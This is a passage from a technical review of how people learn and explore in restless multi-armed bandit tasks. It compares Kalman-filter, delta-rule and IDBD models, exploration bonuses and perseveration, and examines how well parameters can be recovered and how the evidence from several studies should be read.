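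The updating equations suggest that several parameters will be hard to identify from choices. The initial belief variance matters mainly for the first payoff from each machine, so only a few choices carry information about it. The decay centre θ affects estimates only through the pull towards it, which is weak when λ is close to 1. Once σd is five times σo, the gain for a machine in regular use settles at 0.96, and it can never exceed 1, so any larger value of σd gives almost the same estimates.

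*Frontopolar cortex and decision-making efficiency* reports an extreme case, a maximum-likelihood fit to the choices of managers and entrepreneurs that gave 0 for σo, 6.32 for σd and 8.18 for the initial belief variance. When σo is zero, the gain is 1 for every payoff, for any positive values of the other two. The model then values each machine at its last payoff, apart from the pull towards θ. Under softmax, a σd of 1 or 100 would have fitted exactly as well as 6.32, which is only where the search happened to stop.

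For complicated models, Speekenbrink suggests checking the profile likelihood. The analyst fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits the others each time, and plots the best likelihood against the fixed value. A flat curve means the data cannot determine that parameter.

### Recovering players whose parameters are known

A more direct check is a parameter recovery test, which simulates players with known parameters, fits the model to their choices, and compares the estimates with the true values. Researchers did this in 2022 for the Kalman filter with a bonus and perseveration. They simulated 125 players in the four-machine task, with 300 trials each, and based the players' β, φ and ρ on the placebo results of Chakroun and colleagues. The correlations between true and estimated values were 0.91 for β, 0.95 for φ and 0.93 for ρ. With 100 trials they were between 0.82 and 0.87, and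 with 500 trials between 0.94 and 0.96. The estimates showed no systematic bias, and recovery was also good for the quarter of players with the most random choices.

These figures limit how reliable the estimates can be for real people. If estimation errors are independent from one session to the next, the correlation between two sessions is at most the square of the recovery correlation, even for people who have not changed. With 300 trials, this upper limit is about 0.83 for β and 0.90 for φ. With 100 trials, it could be as low as 0.67. The recovery correlations would be lower if the simulated players differed less from one another and the errors stayed the same.

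*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports a similar test with 100 simulated players, but gives results only for the group. The true average φ was 0.879 and the estimate was 0.872, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.83 to 0.91. That interval looks too narrow. The players' φ values had a standard deviation of about 0.85, so the interval for the average of 100 players should be more than three times as wide.

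The 2022 simulations also tested model recovery, which is whether fitting can identify the model that produced the data. The researchers simulated 64 players with each of five models, fitted all five to every player, and chose the winner by leave-one-out comparison. The full model won for 80 per cent of the players simulated with it, but the version with a bonus and no perseveration won for only 47 per cent of its players. A comparison that rejects this version for a single player is therefore weak evidence against it. When the researchers compared the models on each group of 64 players as a whole, the correct model won every time.

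The comparison rarely confused the Kalman filter with a delta rule, classifying only 2 per cent of the full model's players as delta-rule learners. But the delta-rule models in the test had neither a bonus nor perseveration, and they did not change their estimates for unchosen machines, while the filter moved them back towards 50. The test therefore does not show that an analyst could tell the filter from a delta rule that had the same choice rule and gradually returned those estimates to 50.

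A more serious limitation is that the researchers fixed λ, θ, σo and σd at the values that generated the payoffs, both when simulating the Kalman-filter players and when fitting them. Every simulated player therefore had correct beliefs about how the payoffs were generated, and the fit assumed those beliefs instead of estimating them. The high correlations show that 300 trials are enough to recover how such players turn their beliefs into choices, but they are no evidence that an analyst could recover a person's beliefs about how noisy or changeable the machines are. The researchers also tried to estimate these settings, but the fits did not converge when they included more than one player.

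### What fixing the beliefs gains and loses

Fixing the filter's settings removes the scale problem, gives the log-likelihood a single peak, and leaves only three parameters to estimate from a few hundred choices. It also puts everyone's φ on a common scale. Chen and colleagues still fixed both noise variances in their 2025 study of early psychosis.

If the filter is fixed at the true settings, any difference in how people learn has to show up in the other parameters. Suppose a player thinks the machines change very fast and so has a gain of 0.96. They estimate machine A at 70 and machine B at 60, and A then pays 52. Their estimate for A falls to about 53, so they switch to B. A filter with the true settings has a gain of 0.49 and lowers A only to 61, so in the model the player has switched to the worse machine. If B has gone unplayed for a while, the fit may raise φ, as if the player liked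 uncertainty. Otherwise it will lower β, which makes the player look more random even though they chose the machine with the highest estimate.

Wrong assumptions about learning can even reverse the sign of φ. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* includes fits to a UCB program, which adds a bonus for machines it has tried only a few times. With two unchanging machines, the estimate of φ was 1.4, and a positive value is expected for a program that favors uncertain options. In the four-machine restless task, the estimate was about −10. The program treats the means as fixed, so its uncertainty about a machine does not grow while the machine goes unchosen, as the filter's does. The program probably neglected machines it had already tried many times, and because the filter treated those machines as highly uncertain, the fit could describe this only as strong avoidance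 of uncertainty.

A person's negative φ could arise in the same way. Researchers could measure this risk by simulating players with various mistaken beliefs and fitting the model to their choices using the true settings. Neither of the two recovery tests did this.

A compromise is to estimate only what the choices can identify, as Waltz and colleagues did when they fitted a settled gain for each person. The factor c does not affect this gain. An extra learning parameter requires more data, but it lets the model capture fast learning that a filter with fixed settings would misattribute to randomness or curiosity.

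## Whether people update as the filter does

Fixing the filter's settings at their true values assumes that players know how the machines behave. Daw and colleagues (2006) instead estimated almost all the settings from people's choices. The best-fitting model based its estimate of a machine's value almost entirely on the latest payoff, with little averaging over earlier ones.

### Trusting the last payoff

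In interviews after the game, 11 of the 14 players said they occasionally tried the different machines to find out which was currently paying most, and otherwise chose the one they thought was best. Daw and colleagues fitted three models to the group's 4,161 choices. All three learned with a Kalman filter and differed only in their choice rule. Softmax fitted better than ε-greedy by 218 log-likelihood units with the same number of parameters, and adding an exploration bonus did not improve the fit. Under the softmax model, players chose the machine with the highest estimated payoff on 64 per cent of trials.

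This is good evidence that players who passed over the best-looking machine still preferred better machines to worse ones. It does not support the filter over the delta rule, because the researchers did not fit the delta rule. The fitted settings, shown in the next table, are more informative about how the players learned. The table also includes the fit from *Frontopolar cortex and decision-making efficiency*, a 2014 study in which 26 managers and 24 entrepreneurs played 300 trials of the same task. The last two rows are calculated from the settings above them.

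| | True settings | 2006, softmax | 2006, ε-greedy | 2014, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise, σo | 4 | 4 (fixed) | 4 (fixed) | 0 |
| Diffusion, σd | 2.8 | 51.3 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Decay parameter, λ | 0.984 | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.894 |
| Decay centre, θ | 50 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 54.8 |
| Settled gain | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Trials for a neglected machine's estimate to move halfway to the centre | 42 | 9 | 26 | 6 |

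With a gain of 0.99, a machine's estimated value is almost equal to its last payoff, so a single poor payoff can make the player switch.

Uncertainty has almost no effect on this kind of learning. From the second trial on, the gain is about 0.99 whether the player last saw the machine one trial ago or thirty, so a delta rule with a learning rate of 1 would respond to payoffs in nearly the same way.

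The diffusion estimates from the two studies, 51.3 and 6.3, describe nearly the same learner. Only the ratio of diffusion to noise matters, and in both studies that ratio is high enough to give a gain close to 1.

The difference between the fitted and true decay parameters has a large effect, although Daw and colleagues describe the fitted settings as similar to the true ones apart from the speed of diffusion. If a machine last paid 80 and the player then ignores it for ten trials, the player's estimate of its payoff falls to 64 in the 2006 softmax fit and 63 in the 2014 fit. With the true settings, an estimate of 80 would fall only to 75. Two groups of players therefore appear to have relied on the latest payoff from each machine and to have let it fade within about a dozen trials.

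People's estimates may fade toward the average because of ordinary forgetting, but the fading could also reflect curiosity. In the 2006 softmax fit, the estimated value of a machine that last paid 30 rises to 41 after ten trials without being played, compared with 33 under the task's true settings. Bad machines therefore become more attractive the longer the player neglects them, and an exploration bonus would have the same effect.

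Relying on the last payoff does little harm in this task. When a machine is in constant use, the correct filter's estimate just before each new payoff is typically off by 3.9 points, compared with 4.8 for someone who uses only the last payoff, with the correct slight pull towards 50. The machines' means typically lie about 15 points from the centre, so the extra error seldom changes which machine looks best. The player also has only one number per machine to remember. Strong fading does more harm because it can put the estimate for a neglected machine more than 10 points out.

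The estimated gain of 0.99 is uncertain for several reasons. Fitting the same 4,161 choices with an ε-greedy rule gives a gain of 0.87, so the estimate depends on the choice rule, although both values are far above 0.49. The fit also used one value of σd for all 14 players. None of the models included perseveration, and Savi's recovery test raised doubts about three of the model's parameters.

### The filter against the delta rule

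Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, compared several models of how people chose among options whose average rewards changed over time. The Kalman filter with Thompson sampling was the best model for more players than any other model was. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis conclude that a substantial number of people took into account how likely each option was to be the best.

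Many players may still have done something else. The result also concerns the Kalman filter and Thompson sampling together. Thompson sampling needs a belief variance, which a plain delta rule does not have, so a player may match the combination because of how they choose rather than how they learn.

A cleaner test gives both learning rules the same choice rule. Chakroun and colleagues did this with four choice rules for the 31 men in their drug study, and the filter outperformed the delta rule under all four. Tuzsus and colleagues then fitted 21 models, nine with a delta rule and twelve with a filter, to the same men's placebo sessions, and a filter model again performed best. Because the second analysis reuses data from the first, it adds little independent support.

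In Tuzsus and colleagues' analysis, the delta rule's learning rate could vary between players, while the filter's settings were the same for everyone. The filter still performed better, which counts in its favor. But the filter differs from this delta rule in two ways. Its gain rises for neglected machines, from 0.38 for one in constant use to 0.71 after ten trials without use, and its estimates for them drift back towards 50.

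Either difference could have decided the comparison. The 2006 and 2014 fits suggest that it was the fading, because they combined a nearly constant gain with rapid fading. A delta rule with forgetting, in which the estimates for unchosen machines also fade, would test this directly, but none of the nine delta-rule models included forgetting.

Brands, Mathar and Peters (2025), in *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration*, did include forgetting in their delta-rule models, but for a different task, the two-step task. The player first chooses between two options, each of which leads to its own pair of further options 70 per cent of the time and to the other pair 30 per cent of the time. The player then picks one of the pair and sees its reward. The rewards of the four final options drift, so the second step resembles a restless bandit in which the player cannot always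 reach the option they want.

Brands and colleagues reanalysed two sets of data. In one, 39 men received points between 0 and 100, and in the other, 100 people either won or did not. Models with a Kalman filter fitted noticeably worse than the delta rule in both. In the points data, the estimate for an unchosen option kept about 99 per cent of its distance from the middle value on each trial, so forgetting can hardly explain the worse fit there. The learning rate for the final options was high in the points data, at 0.82 (95 per cent interval 0.64 to 0.96), and 0.45 in the win-or-lose data.

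The high learning rate for points fits well with the results from the four-machine task. The filter's worse performance is harder to interpret, because players in the two-step task must also learn where each first choice leads, which may leave them less attention for tracking four uncertainties. People might adjust their learning rate in a simple game but not in a complicated one.

Other evidence supports Bayesian learning but not the Kalman filter in particular. In a restless bandit with six options, whose chances of winning and losing changed at different rates, a Bayesian model predicted choices better than either a delta rule or Pearce and Hall's rule. The model allowed for ordinary uncertainty about each option and also for unexpected changes, which a Kalman filter does not.

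### Matching the average player

In 2018, researchers tested the filter without fitting any parameters. They recruited 700 people online, and each played three games of 50 choices among six options. At the start, two options had a mean of 80 points, one had 60, one had 40 and two had 20. Individual payoffs varied around each option's mean with a standard deviation of 6. The means stayed fixed for some players, while for others they took random steps on every trial with a standard deviation of 6 or 12. One experiment kept rewards between 1 and 99, and a second removed the upper limit, so one option could become much better than the rest.

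About half the players had the standard game, in which all six options stayed available. For comparison, the researchers simulated a player that learned with a Kalman filter and chose by Thompson sampling. The filter used the true settings and started with very vague beliefs. The simulated player made its own choices and received its own payoffs, with no information about what people had done. The researchers then calculated how often people and the simulated player chose one of the two best options in each block of five trials.

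The two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96, depending on the game. People chose a good option only slightly less often than the simulated player. The researchers adjusted no parameters to the data, so flexible fitting cannot explain the match.

But a correlation of this kind largely measures whether people and the model do well in the same conditions. In the last block of the first experiment, people chose a good option on 96 per cent of trials when the means were fixed, 68 per cent when they drifted slowly and 50 per cent when they drifted fast, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Any reasonable learner improves during a game and does worse when the options keep changing, so a delta rule, which the researchers did not try, might also have correlated highly with people.

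Averages also hide how individuals learn. If 100 players each discover a good option suddenly, at different moments, and then stay with it, every individual record contains one abrupt jump. The average, however, rises smoothly, like the record of a learner who improves a little on each trial. A group of very fast and very slow learners can also have the same average as a group of moderate ones.

The other half of the players behaved differently from the simulated player despite a high correlation with it. In their version of the game, an option vanished for good if the player went 15 choices without picking it. The correlation was still between 0.83 and 0.96, but people chose good options much less often than the simulated player and typically ended with three or four options left, compared with its one or two. They were evidently choosing some options to keep them available, which a filter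 with Thompson sampling gives no weight to.

In the standard game too, people differed from the simulated player, switching between options slightly less often when the means drifted. The researchers suggest that people may have underestimated how fast the options changed, whereas the 2006 fit suggested that players greatly overestimated it. The two results are easier to reconcile when expressed as learning rates. The correct settled gain is 0.62 with steps of 6 points and 0.83 with steps of 12, so a player who always relied heavily on the last payoff would be close to correct in the faster game and far from correct in the four-machine task. A habit of repeating choices could also reduce switching, whatever the player believed about the drift.

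People also learned from one game to the next. In the first experiment, the average reward rose from 65.5 points per choice in the first game to 70.5 in the third, while the simulated player behaved the same way in every game. Many people also began by going through the options in order, from A to F, two or three times, whereas a Thompson sampler tries unknown options in a random order.

Predicting single choices is a different test, because each prediction is based on the person's own earlier choices and payoffs. This can reveal differences in learning that averages hide, but it also makes prediction easier, because the model's errors don't carry over into later predictions. If someone has just chosen the same machine five times, a model can do well by predicting that they will choose it again.

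Simulated choices from Tuzsus and colleagues' best model matched the typical player's 67 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the typical player switched machines on only 31.5 per cent of trials, so always predicting a repeat would have been right about 68 per cent of the time. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because its simulated choices were drawn at random from its probabilities instead of being its best guess on each trial. Still, the 67 per cent agreement is not much evidence that the model describes learning correctly.

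### A learning rate that responds to errors

*Modelling human exploration with light-weight meta reinforcement learning algorithms* (Ferguson, Fyshe and White, 2025) compared the filter with a version of incremental delta-bar-delta (IDBD), a learning rule that Richard Sutton published in 1992. This version keeps a separate learning rate and a running record of recent prediction errors for each option, and it adjusts the learning rate on a different basis from the filter.

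The learning rate rises when a new error has the same sign as the record and falls when the signs differ. The idea is that a series of payoffs above the estimate suggests the estimate is lagging behind a real change, while errors that alternate in sign suggest noise. In the version Ferguson and colleagues used, one payoff can raise the learning rate by at most 16 per cent or lower it by at most 14 per cent.

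Unlike the filter's gain, the learning rate in IDBD depends on the payoffs themselves. A machine that has improved steadily would have a higher learning rate than one whose payoffs have fluctuated around its estimate. Going a long time without playing a machine does not change its learning rate under IDBD.

In the study, 204 students played two of three games with four options. In the drifting game, the means moved as in the four-machine task. In the volatile game, they stayed constant for 20 to 30 trials and then jumped by 10 to 15 points. In the stationary game, they did not change within a block. All three models used softmax. IDBD fitted best for 59 per cent of players in the drifting game, 64 per cent in the volatile game and 88 per cent in the stationary game.

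These figures overstate the case for IDBD. Ferguson and colleagues estimated IDBD's starting value for the options separately for each person, but fixed the starting value for the filter and the delta rule at 100 points, well above what most machines gave, which makes untried machines extremely attractive. If the first machine gives 70 points, the filter, with the true noise variance and a β of 0.1, predicts only about a 2 per cent chance that the player will choose it again. Anyone who stayed with a decent first machine would therefore count heavily against the filter, however they actually learned.

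The results are consistent with this explanation. IDBD had its largest advantage in the stationary game, which had six blocks of 50 trials. The other games had three blocks of 100, so players started afresh half as often and starting values mattered less. The speed at which IDBD adjusts its learning rates, by contrast, made so little difference in simulations that the researchers fixed it at one value for all players. The filter's equations, as printed, also count the drift twice, once in the belief variance and again in the gain.

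The delta rule and the filter had the same starting value and the same number of fitted parameters, which makes the comparison fairer. Ferguson and colleagues used each person's best-fitting parameters from one game to simulate the other game that person had played. The filter came closer than the delta rule to people's rate of choosing the best machine, but the delta rule came closer to how often they switched, both overall and after a loss. IDBD was the closest of the three on switching, staying after a win and switching after a loss, but the worst at matching how often people chose the best machine.

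Most of these measures concern staying and switching, but none of the three models included perseveration, so a person who repeats choices from habit would look like someone with an unusual learning rule. The players' course credit also did not depend on their points, so some may have had little reason to track the machines carefully.

### Models learned from choices

Researchers wrote all the models discussed so far by hand, and people may use a rule that nobody has thought of. One way to look for such a rule is to train a recurrent neural network on people's choices. The network carries an internal state from one trial to the next, as the filter carries its means and variances, but training determines what the state represents. Another way is to have a language model write candidate learning rules as short computer programs, which researchers then fit to data from people or animals. *Using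 Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes this approach and credits Castro and colleagues with using it to identify strategies in bandit tasks.

If a learned model predicts choices better than the filter, the filter must be missing something, though not necessarily about how people learn from rewards. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (2026) shows this with simulated players in a restless bandit with four options. Three kinds of neural network learned to predict the players' choices, first from past choices and rewards and then from past choices alone. One of the networks gave the actual choice a typical probability of 0.68 with rewards and 0.62 without them, compared with 0.25 for guessing.

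The simulated players in that comparison had no built-in habit of repeating choices. The networks could do well without information about rewards because players' choices partly reflect the rewards they have received. Someone who has stayed with a machine for ten trials has probably been earning well from it, and someone who has just returned to a machine after trying two others has probably found those two disappointing. A network can use these patterns without representing the machines' values.

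A fair contest would therefore give the filter some access to the person's earlier choices as well. The usual perseveration term covers only the last one. Tuzsus and colleagues replaced it with a habit strength for each machine, which follows its own delta rule:

new habit strength = old habit strength + αh × (choice − old habit strength),

where the choice counts as 1 for the machine the player has just picked and 0 for the others. In the typical player, αh was 0.57, so the latest choice carried 57 per cent of the weight, the one before it about 25 per cent and the one before that about 11 per cent. The best of the 21 models for people combined this habit with the filter and an exploration bonus. In simulations, estimates of αh correlated only 0.49 with the true values, so the exact weights are uncertain. Brands and colleagues also found that habits extending beyond the last choice improved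 every version of their model in both sets of data.

The usual fit may also miss changes in a player's parameters during a game, because it gives each person one value of β for the whole session. A player may learn quickly at first, then settle into a routine and lose concentration towards the end. *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters* keeps the filter's equations and uses a recurrent network to estimate how the parameters of the choice rule change from trial to trial, with data from 44 people who chose between two options. This approach can show that a player has become more erratic, but it still assumes that people learn as the filter does.

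## Whether uncertainty attracts people or puts them off

A player can use uncertainty when learning but ignore it when choosing. The exploration bonus, φ, is positive if uncertainty attracts the player and negative if it puts them off. Researchers have reported positive, negative and near-zero values. Some of these results conflict because the tasks differed, and others because the researchers fitted different models to similar choices.

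### A bonus of a thousandth of a point

In the *Supplementary Methods* to their 2006 paper, Daw and colleagues report a fitted φ of 0.0000076, which explains why the bonus did not improve the fit. With the other settings of that fit, the belief standard deviation for a machine cannot exceed about 133 points, so the bonus is at most a thousandth of a point.

All 14 players shared this φ, so opposite effects in curious and cautious players could have cancelled out. Daw and colleagues also fitted each player separately. For 13 of the 14, φ was within two standard errors of zero. In a likelihood-ratio test, however, the bonus improved the fit for 8 players, although φ was negative for 4 of them. It was negative for 8 of the 14 players overall. Daw and colleagues concluded that the term reflected a tendency to repeat choices, not an interest in uncertain machines.

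They also checked how much exploration the bonus could explain. When players chose a machine that did not have the highest estimated payoff, adding the bonus put that machine on top in only about 10 per cent of cases. In the rest, only the randomness of softmax could account for the choice.

### Good machines are also familiar ones

People play good machines more often, so the machine with the highest belief mean usually has the lowest belief variance. Suppose a player has settled on a machine with an estimated mean of 70 and has not played another, now estimated at 50, for thirty trials. With the true settings of the four-machine task, the belief standard deviations are 3.9 and 12.4 points. The first machine's mean plus bonus is higher unless φ is above about 2.4. We would therefore expect the player to stay with it whether they dislike uncertainty, ignore it or like it quite a lot.

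Because of this overlap, an error in the model of learning can also distort the estimate of φ. If the model underestimates how much a player values their favourite machine, the player will seem to choose it too often, and the excess can be mistaken for a dislike of the less familiar machines.

Habit can also look like a dislike of uncertainty. Chakroun and colleagues show one player's fit from their drug study, with a φ of 1.34 and a perseveration value, ρ, of 4.11 points. The next table again uses the task's true settings, and compares the machine this player has just been using with another that has the same estimated mean.

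| Trials since the other machine last paid | Its extra bonus, in points | Extra bonus minus habit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | −3.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 11.4 | 7.3 |

The player likes uncertainty but still prefers the familiar machine until the other one has gone unplayed for about six trials. A model without ρ has to describe both the early reluctance and the later attraction with φ alone, so its estimate of φ will be too low.

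Another habit can make the estimate of φ too high. Some people stay with a machine after a good payoff and leave it after a disappointing one, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. They switch to a machine they have seen less recently, so they appear to be seeking uncertainty. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* reports that omitting such habits from a model inflates the estimated effect of uncertainty.

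### What changes when the model includes habit

The Kalman filter with a bonus and perseveration predicted choices best among Chakroun and colleagues' eight models, in the placebo session and in both drug sessions. In the placebo session, including perseveration raised the group average of φ from 0.16 to 0.95 and reduced the number of men with a negative φ from 13 of 31 to 6. Individual estimates with and without perseveration had a correlation of 0.90, so including it raised most men's φ without greatly changing their order. At a φ of 0.95, a machine that has not been played for ten trials gets a bonus about 4.4 points larger than the machine in constant use.

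Chakroun and colleagues add that their group had refitted the original 2006 choices, and that the model with a bonus and perseveration again fitted best. The near-zero bonus estimated in 2006 therefore seems to result more from the model used than from how the players chose.

The value of 0.95 is still uncertain. Chakroun and colleagues fixed the filter at the task's true settings, so what looks like curiosity in the fit may be fast learning. The model also had no term for leaving an option after a loss. On the other hand, ρ covers only the last choice, so the longer habits that Tuzsus and colleagues found in the same men could still lower the estimate of φ.

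### Letting the experimenter choose first

These problems shrink if the experimenter decides what the player sees before the player can choose freely. Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced such a task in 2014. Players chose between two machines with fixed mean payoffs, but the experimenter dictated the first four choices, which showed the player either two payoffs from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. The player then had either one free choice or six.

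The less familiar machine was now as likely to look good as bad, so value and uncertainty were no longer correlated on the first free choice. They become correlated again once the player starts to favor the better machine.

The length of the game provides a second control. When people have six free choices, what they learn from the first can improve the later ones. When they have only one, information has no further use, so a preference for the less familiar machine can only be a matter of taste. Wilson and colleagues found that people chose the less familiar machine more often in the longer games. When people had seen both machines equally often, they also chose the one with the lower average more often in the longer games. Neither a general liking for uncertainty nor a fixed habit of repeating choices would explain the first result, because either would affect short and long games alike.

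A similar preference appears when people choose sources of information. In *Polarity of uncertainty representation during exploration and exploitation in ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Trudel, Scholl and colleagues found that people choosing between predictors of future events favored the ones they were uncertain about in early encounters.

### How the assumption of drift enlarges the bonus

Guo and Yu reanalysed data from a three-machine version of the forced-choice task, in which 21 players each played 128 games. In half of the games, the six forced choices left out one machine, and in the other half they included each machine twice. The player then made between one and six free choices, without knowing in advance how many there would be.

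In the games with unequal information, 19 of the players chose the machine they had never seen on an average of 68 per cent of first free choices, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. This basic result doesn't depend on a model. Someone who cared only about the next payoff would choose the unseen machine only if they expected it to pay more than both of the others.

Guo and Yu then compared a delta rule, a filter for stable means and a filter for drifting means, each with and without a bonus. For the delta rule, the bonus depended on how often the player had seen each machine. A bonus improved the fit of all three models, and the filter for drifting means with a bonus fitted best. For every player but one, it predicted choices better than the delta rule with a bonus.

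One recorded game shows why a simple count does worse than the filter. The player tried the unseen machine, received 24 points and left at once. In the filter, a first payoff removes most of the uncertainty, so the bonus for returning drops sharply. The count-based rule keeps the machine attractive for too long because the first visit lowers the bonus by no more than any later visit does.

The average φ in the drifting filter was 4.05, much larger than the effect of uncertainty in the other two models. Belief standard deviations in this task are typically between 10 and 20 points, so the bonus is worth about 40 to 80 points, as much as the payoffs. In Guo and Yu's simulations, estimates of φ had a correlation of 0.90 with the true values.

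But the same fit gave a decay centre of −82, although no machine could pay less than 1 point. With the average decay parameter of 0.94, the estimate for an unseen machine falls from 40 to about 2 during the six forced choices. Estimates for the other machines fall too, but their observed payoffs raise them again. Much of the large bonus therefore offsets the low value the model gives to unseen machines. At a belief standard deviation of 18, a φ of about 2 offsets a fall of 38 points.

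The stable filter predicted the first free choice almost as well, giving people's actual choices an average probability only about 0.01 lower. On this choice, which best separates value from uncertainty, the two filters therefore describe nearly the same behavior with very different bonuses. We can conclude that most players sought out the unseen machine, but the figure of 4.05 depends on the fading that goes with it.

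The two players with a negative φ also show how much its sign depends on the rest of the model. They chose the unseen machine on 50 and 44 per cent of first free choices, less often than the other players but more often than chance. A player who expects an unknown machine to be good may try it often without liking uncertainty.

### A shift in preference or a change in slope

Forced choices separate uncertainty from value, but uncertainty can affect choice in more than one way. In 2018, Gershman published two experiments that used two machines at a time to distinguish an uncertainty bonus from Thompson sampling.

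A player chooses the first machine more often as its lead in estimated mean grows, and a graph of this relationship is an S-shaped curve. A bonus for uncertainty shifts the curve sideways, because the player may choose the less familiar machine even when its estimated mean is slightly lower. Thompson sampling makes the curve less steep when total uncertainty is high.

Gershman's hybrid rule allows for both effects:

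P(1) = Φ[w₁(m₁ − m₂) + w₂(√v₁ − √v₂) + w₃(m₁ − m₂)/√(v₁ + v₂)].

The weight w₁ measures the ordinary effect of value, w₂ the attraction of the more uncertain machine, and w₃ the effect of value scaled by total uncertainty. If the means are equal, the first and last terms are zero, and any preference must come from w₂. If the standard deviations are equal, the middle term is zero, and more uncertainty can only flatten the curve. For example, a pure Thompson sampler with a 5-point lead for the first machine chooses it 88 per cent of the time when both standard deviations are 3 points, and 65 per cent when both are 9.

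Gershman found both a shift and a change in slope, and the hybrid rule fitted best. Fan, Gershman and Phelps (2023), in *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration*, later found similar results in a much larger sample of 985 people across two studies. Participants combined directed exploration, random exploration and a form of exploration that did not depend on uncertainty. People with more somatic anxiety, meaning anxiety felt as bodily symptoms, showed less directed exploration.

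Chakroun and colleagues found no such change in slope when they added a term for total uncertainty at the request of their reviewers, who included Gershman. The length of their games may explain this. In a short game with stable machines, total uncertainty starts high and falls with every payoff. In a 300-trial restless game, it rises and falls within a narrower range, so the data contain less information about its effect. Their term also summed the uncertainty of four machines, which differs slightly from Gershman's formula.

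In short, stable games, a player who only counted how many times each machine had been played could produce the same results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people respond to how much they know, but not that they calculate a variance.

### Players who avoid the unknown

The clearest evidence that people avoid uncertainty comes from a game with six machines. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2011), in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, analysed about 500 choices from each of 62 people. On each of the three blue machines, players could win one Swiss franc, lose one or get nothing. The three red machines worked the same way with two francs. From time to time, the chances of winning and losing changed suddenly for all the machines of one colour, without any signal to the player.

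Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts used a Bayesian learner that estimated the probability of each outcome and discarded old evidence when a jump seemed likely, rather than a Kalman filter. They then either added the learner's uncertainty about a machine to the machine's expected value or subtracted it. Subtracting uncertainty fit players' choices better than ignoring it, while adding it fit them worse. Subtracting it also gave the best fit for 30 new players who received the same full description of the game.

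Habit is an obvious alternative explanation, since the model had no perseveration term. A second paper, *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2012), reports that the avoidance remained when the analysis allowed for repeated choices, and that repetition had only a minor role in this game.

They also propose that people have two opposing motives, curiosity about new opportunities and caution about possible dangers. Their model gives a bonus to the other machines of a colour when the latest outcome suggests this colour has just changed, and lowers the value of the machine just played. This model fitted 95 per cent of the players better than the model with only the uncertainty penalty. Combining it with the penalty improved the fit further for 82 per cent.

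In this account, people leave a machine when they think the world has changed but otherwise prefer the machines they know. However, the bonus after an apparent change is hard to separate from win-stay, lose-shift. A surprising loss makes a change seem more likely, so the model would also fit the choices of anyone who simply leaves after such a loss well.

Cautious players could earn more in this game. On any trial, each red machine jumped with probability 1 in 4 and each blue one with probability 1 in 16, so what a player learned about a red machine stayed current for about four trials on average. A machine's expected value could also turn negative. As with the frequently replaced coin in Liu and colleagues' example, information went out of date too quickly to be worth much. When Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts simulated 500 games, players with a penalty for uncertainty earned more than players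 with a bonus for it or players who ignored it. Players who combined the penalty with the bonus after apparent changes earned the most.

These simulated players all used softmax, which makes a player sometimes choose unknown machines at random. A penalty on uncertainty reduces these random choices. Its success shows that avoiding uncertainty need not be a mistake for a player whose choices are already noisy, but not that the best possible player would dislike uncertainty.

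Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts suggest that the 2006 study missed the effect of uncertainty because uncertainty hardly varied between its machines. This seems doubtful because, with the true settings, the standard deviation of the belief about a machine unplayed for thirty trials is about three times that for a machine in constant use. The lack of a perseveration term is a better explanation.

### Approaching uncertainty up to a point

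When people earn no rewards while exploring, value cannot be confused with uncertainty. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a study in which 194 people explored four tables, each with two decks of blue and orange cards. On each trial, the player chose between two tables and drew one card. After at least ten draws, a test could come at any time. The experimenters then named a winning colour, and the player earned money by picking the deck with more of that colour on each table.

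The researchers tested whether players chose the table they were most uncertain about, the one where the next card was likely to teach them most, or the one they had visited least. Uncertainty predicted choices best. People tended to choose the table they had visited more often, which is evidence against simple counting, at least in this task. A table can remain uncertain after many cards if its decks are nearly alike, so here, unlike in a Kalman filter, uncertainty depends on which cards the player has seen as well as how many.

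When people's overall uncertainty about the two tables on offer was below a certain level, they favored the more uncertain table. Above that level, they strongly favored the one they knew better. An earlier sample of 62 people showed much the same pattern. The researchers interpret the reversal as a way of limiting mental effort. People who generally approached uncertainty did better on the test, and those who avoided it when overall uncertainty was high did no worse.

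A single φ cannot describe this reversal. If players in a bandit task also sought uncertainty at some times and avoided it at others, the fitted φ would average over both, and its sign could depend on how much of the game they spent doing each. The experiment does not show whether bandit players would behave this way, because its own players never had to give up a reward to get information.

### Different people, opposite signs

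An average φ near zero could also come from a mixture of people with opposite preferences. *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making* tested this with 56 people choosing between two machines. The machines' means jumped without warning between three levels, and after every eight free choices the experimenter dictated the next four. The dictated choices kept the effects of value and uncertainty separable throughout a long game. Because the means jumped, a count of old visits was a poor measure of what a player still knew.

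Some people sought uncertainty and others avoided it, and their preferences were similar in a second session on another day. Players occasionally reported how confident they were about a machine's value. These reports had an average correlation of 0.30 with a Bayesian learner's confidence, so people seem to have a rough sense of their own uncertainty. The journal *eLife* assessed the evidence as solid but asked for more careful claims about how stable the individual differences are.

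Uncertainty had a real but very small effect. The next table shows how much the average predicted probability of people's choices fell when the researchers removed one factor from the full model.

| Factor removed | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Difference in expected reward | 7.28 |
| Tendency to repeat | 5.72 |
| Response to the last prediction error | 0.47 |
| Difference in uncertainty | 0.11 |
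| Total uncertainty | 0.07 |

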